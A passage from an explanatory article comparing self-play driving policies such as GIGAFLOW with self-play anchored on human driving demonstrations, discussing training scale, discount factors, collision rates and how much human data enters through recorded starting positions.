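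There is less evidence that GIGAFLOW is brittle. One GIGAFLOW network did well on three benchmarks without training on any of them, while the spiced drivers trained and tested on scenes from the same Waymo dataset. Other groups have had difficulty matching GIGAFLOW, which could mean that its recipe is fragile, but they also used much less training.

The main limitation of this comparison is that the plain self-play driver, which had 2.1% at-fault collisions, was trained differently from GIGAFLOW. It had a fiftieth of the training, a network about a tenth as large, and no reward terms for comfort or lane direction. It also had a much stronger incentive to hurry. Its discount factor was 0.99 for each tenth of a second, so arriving after 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8 reduces the value of the goal by 23%. In GIGAFLOW, the same delay reduces it by less than 1%. The anchor may therefore be correcting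 haste that a different discount factor would have prevented. The comparison shows that human data improves self-play with a minimal reward, but not that it works better than GIGAFLOW's reward terms.

Some rules are also easier to put in a reward than to learn from these recordings. Unlike GIGAFLOW's drivers, the spiced drivers get no information about traffic lights, so their anchor learns from recordings of people stopping for lights that are missing from its input.

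The two approaches can be combined. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest adding GIGAFLOW's "blind" drivers and random noise to make their own drivers more robust. They also suggest letting the anchor drive some of the other cars, so that the learner encounters more human-like behaviour in training. A fair test of the dispute would be to train GIGAFLOW's drivers and a minimal-reward version in the same simulator, each with and without an anchor.

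### The human data in the starting positions

The driver listed as having no human data still learned from human traffic, because its starting positions and goals came from Waymo recordings. These positions and goals show which lanes people use, how closely they queue and roughly how far they travel in nine seconds. The 50,000 training scenes add up to 125 hours of recorded traffic, 250 times as much as the 30 minutes of demonstrations.

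The number of training scenes affected the at-fault rate more than the demonstrations did. On the 200 hard scenes in which people's recorded movements were replayed, plain self-play had an at-fault rate of 46.2% after training on 10 scenes and 4.9% after training on 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of demonstrations lowered these rates to 34.6% and 2.6%. Part of the benefit of more scenes surely comes from the greater variety of roads, which a developer could also get from maps.

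The starts and goals can be generated instead of taken from recordings. NOMAD, trained with generated starts and goals and an anchor from Boston, did almost as well in Singapore as a version that Wang and colleagues trained with access to 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes. So much of what an anchor provides, such as a human-like pace, seems to carry over between cities. Local customs about who gives way may not carry over, and Wang and colleagues list them among the things that are hard to capture in a map.
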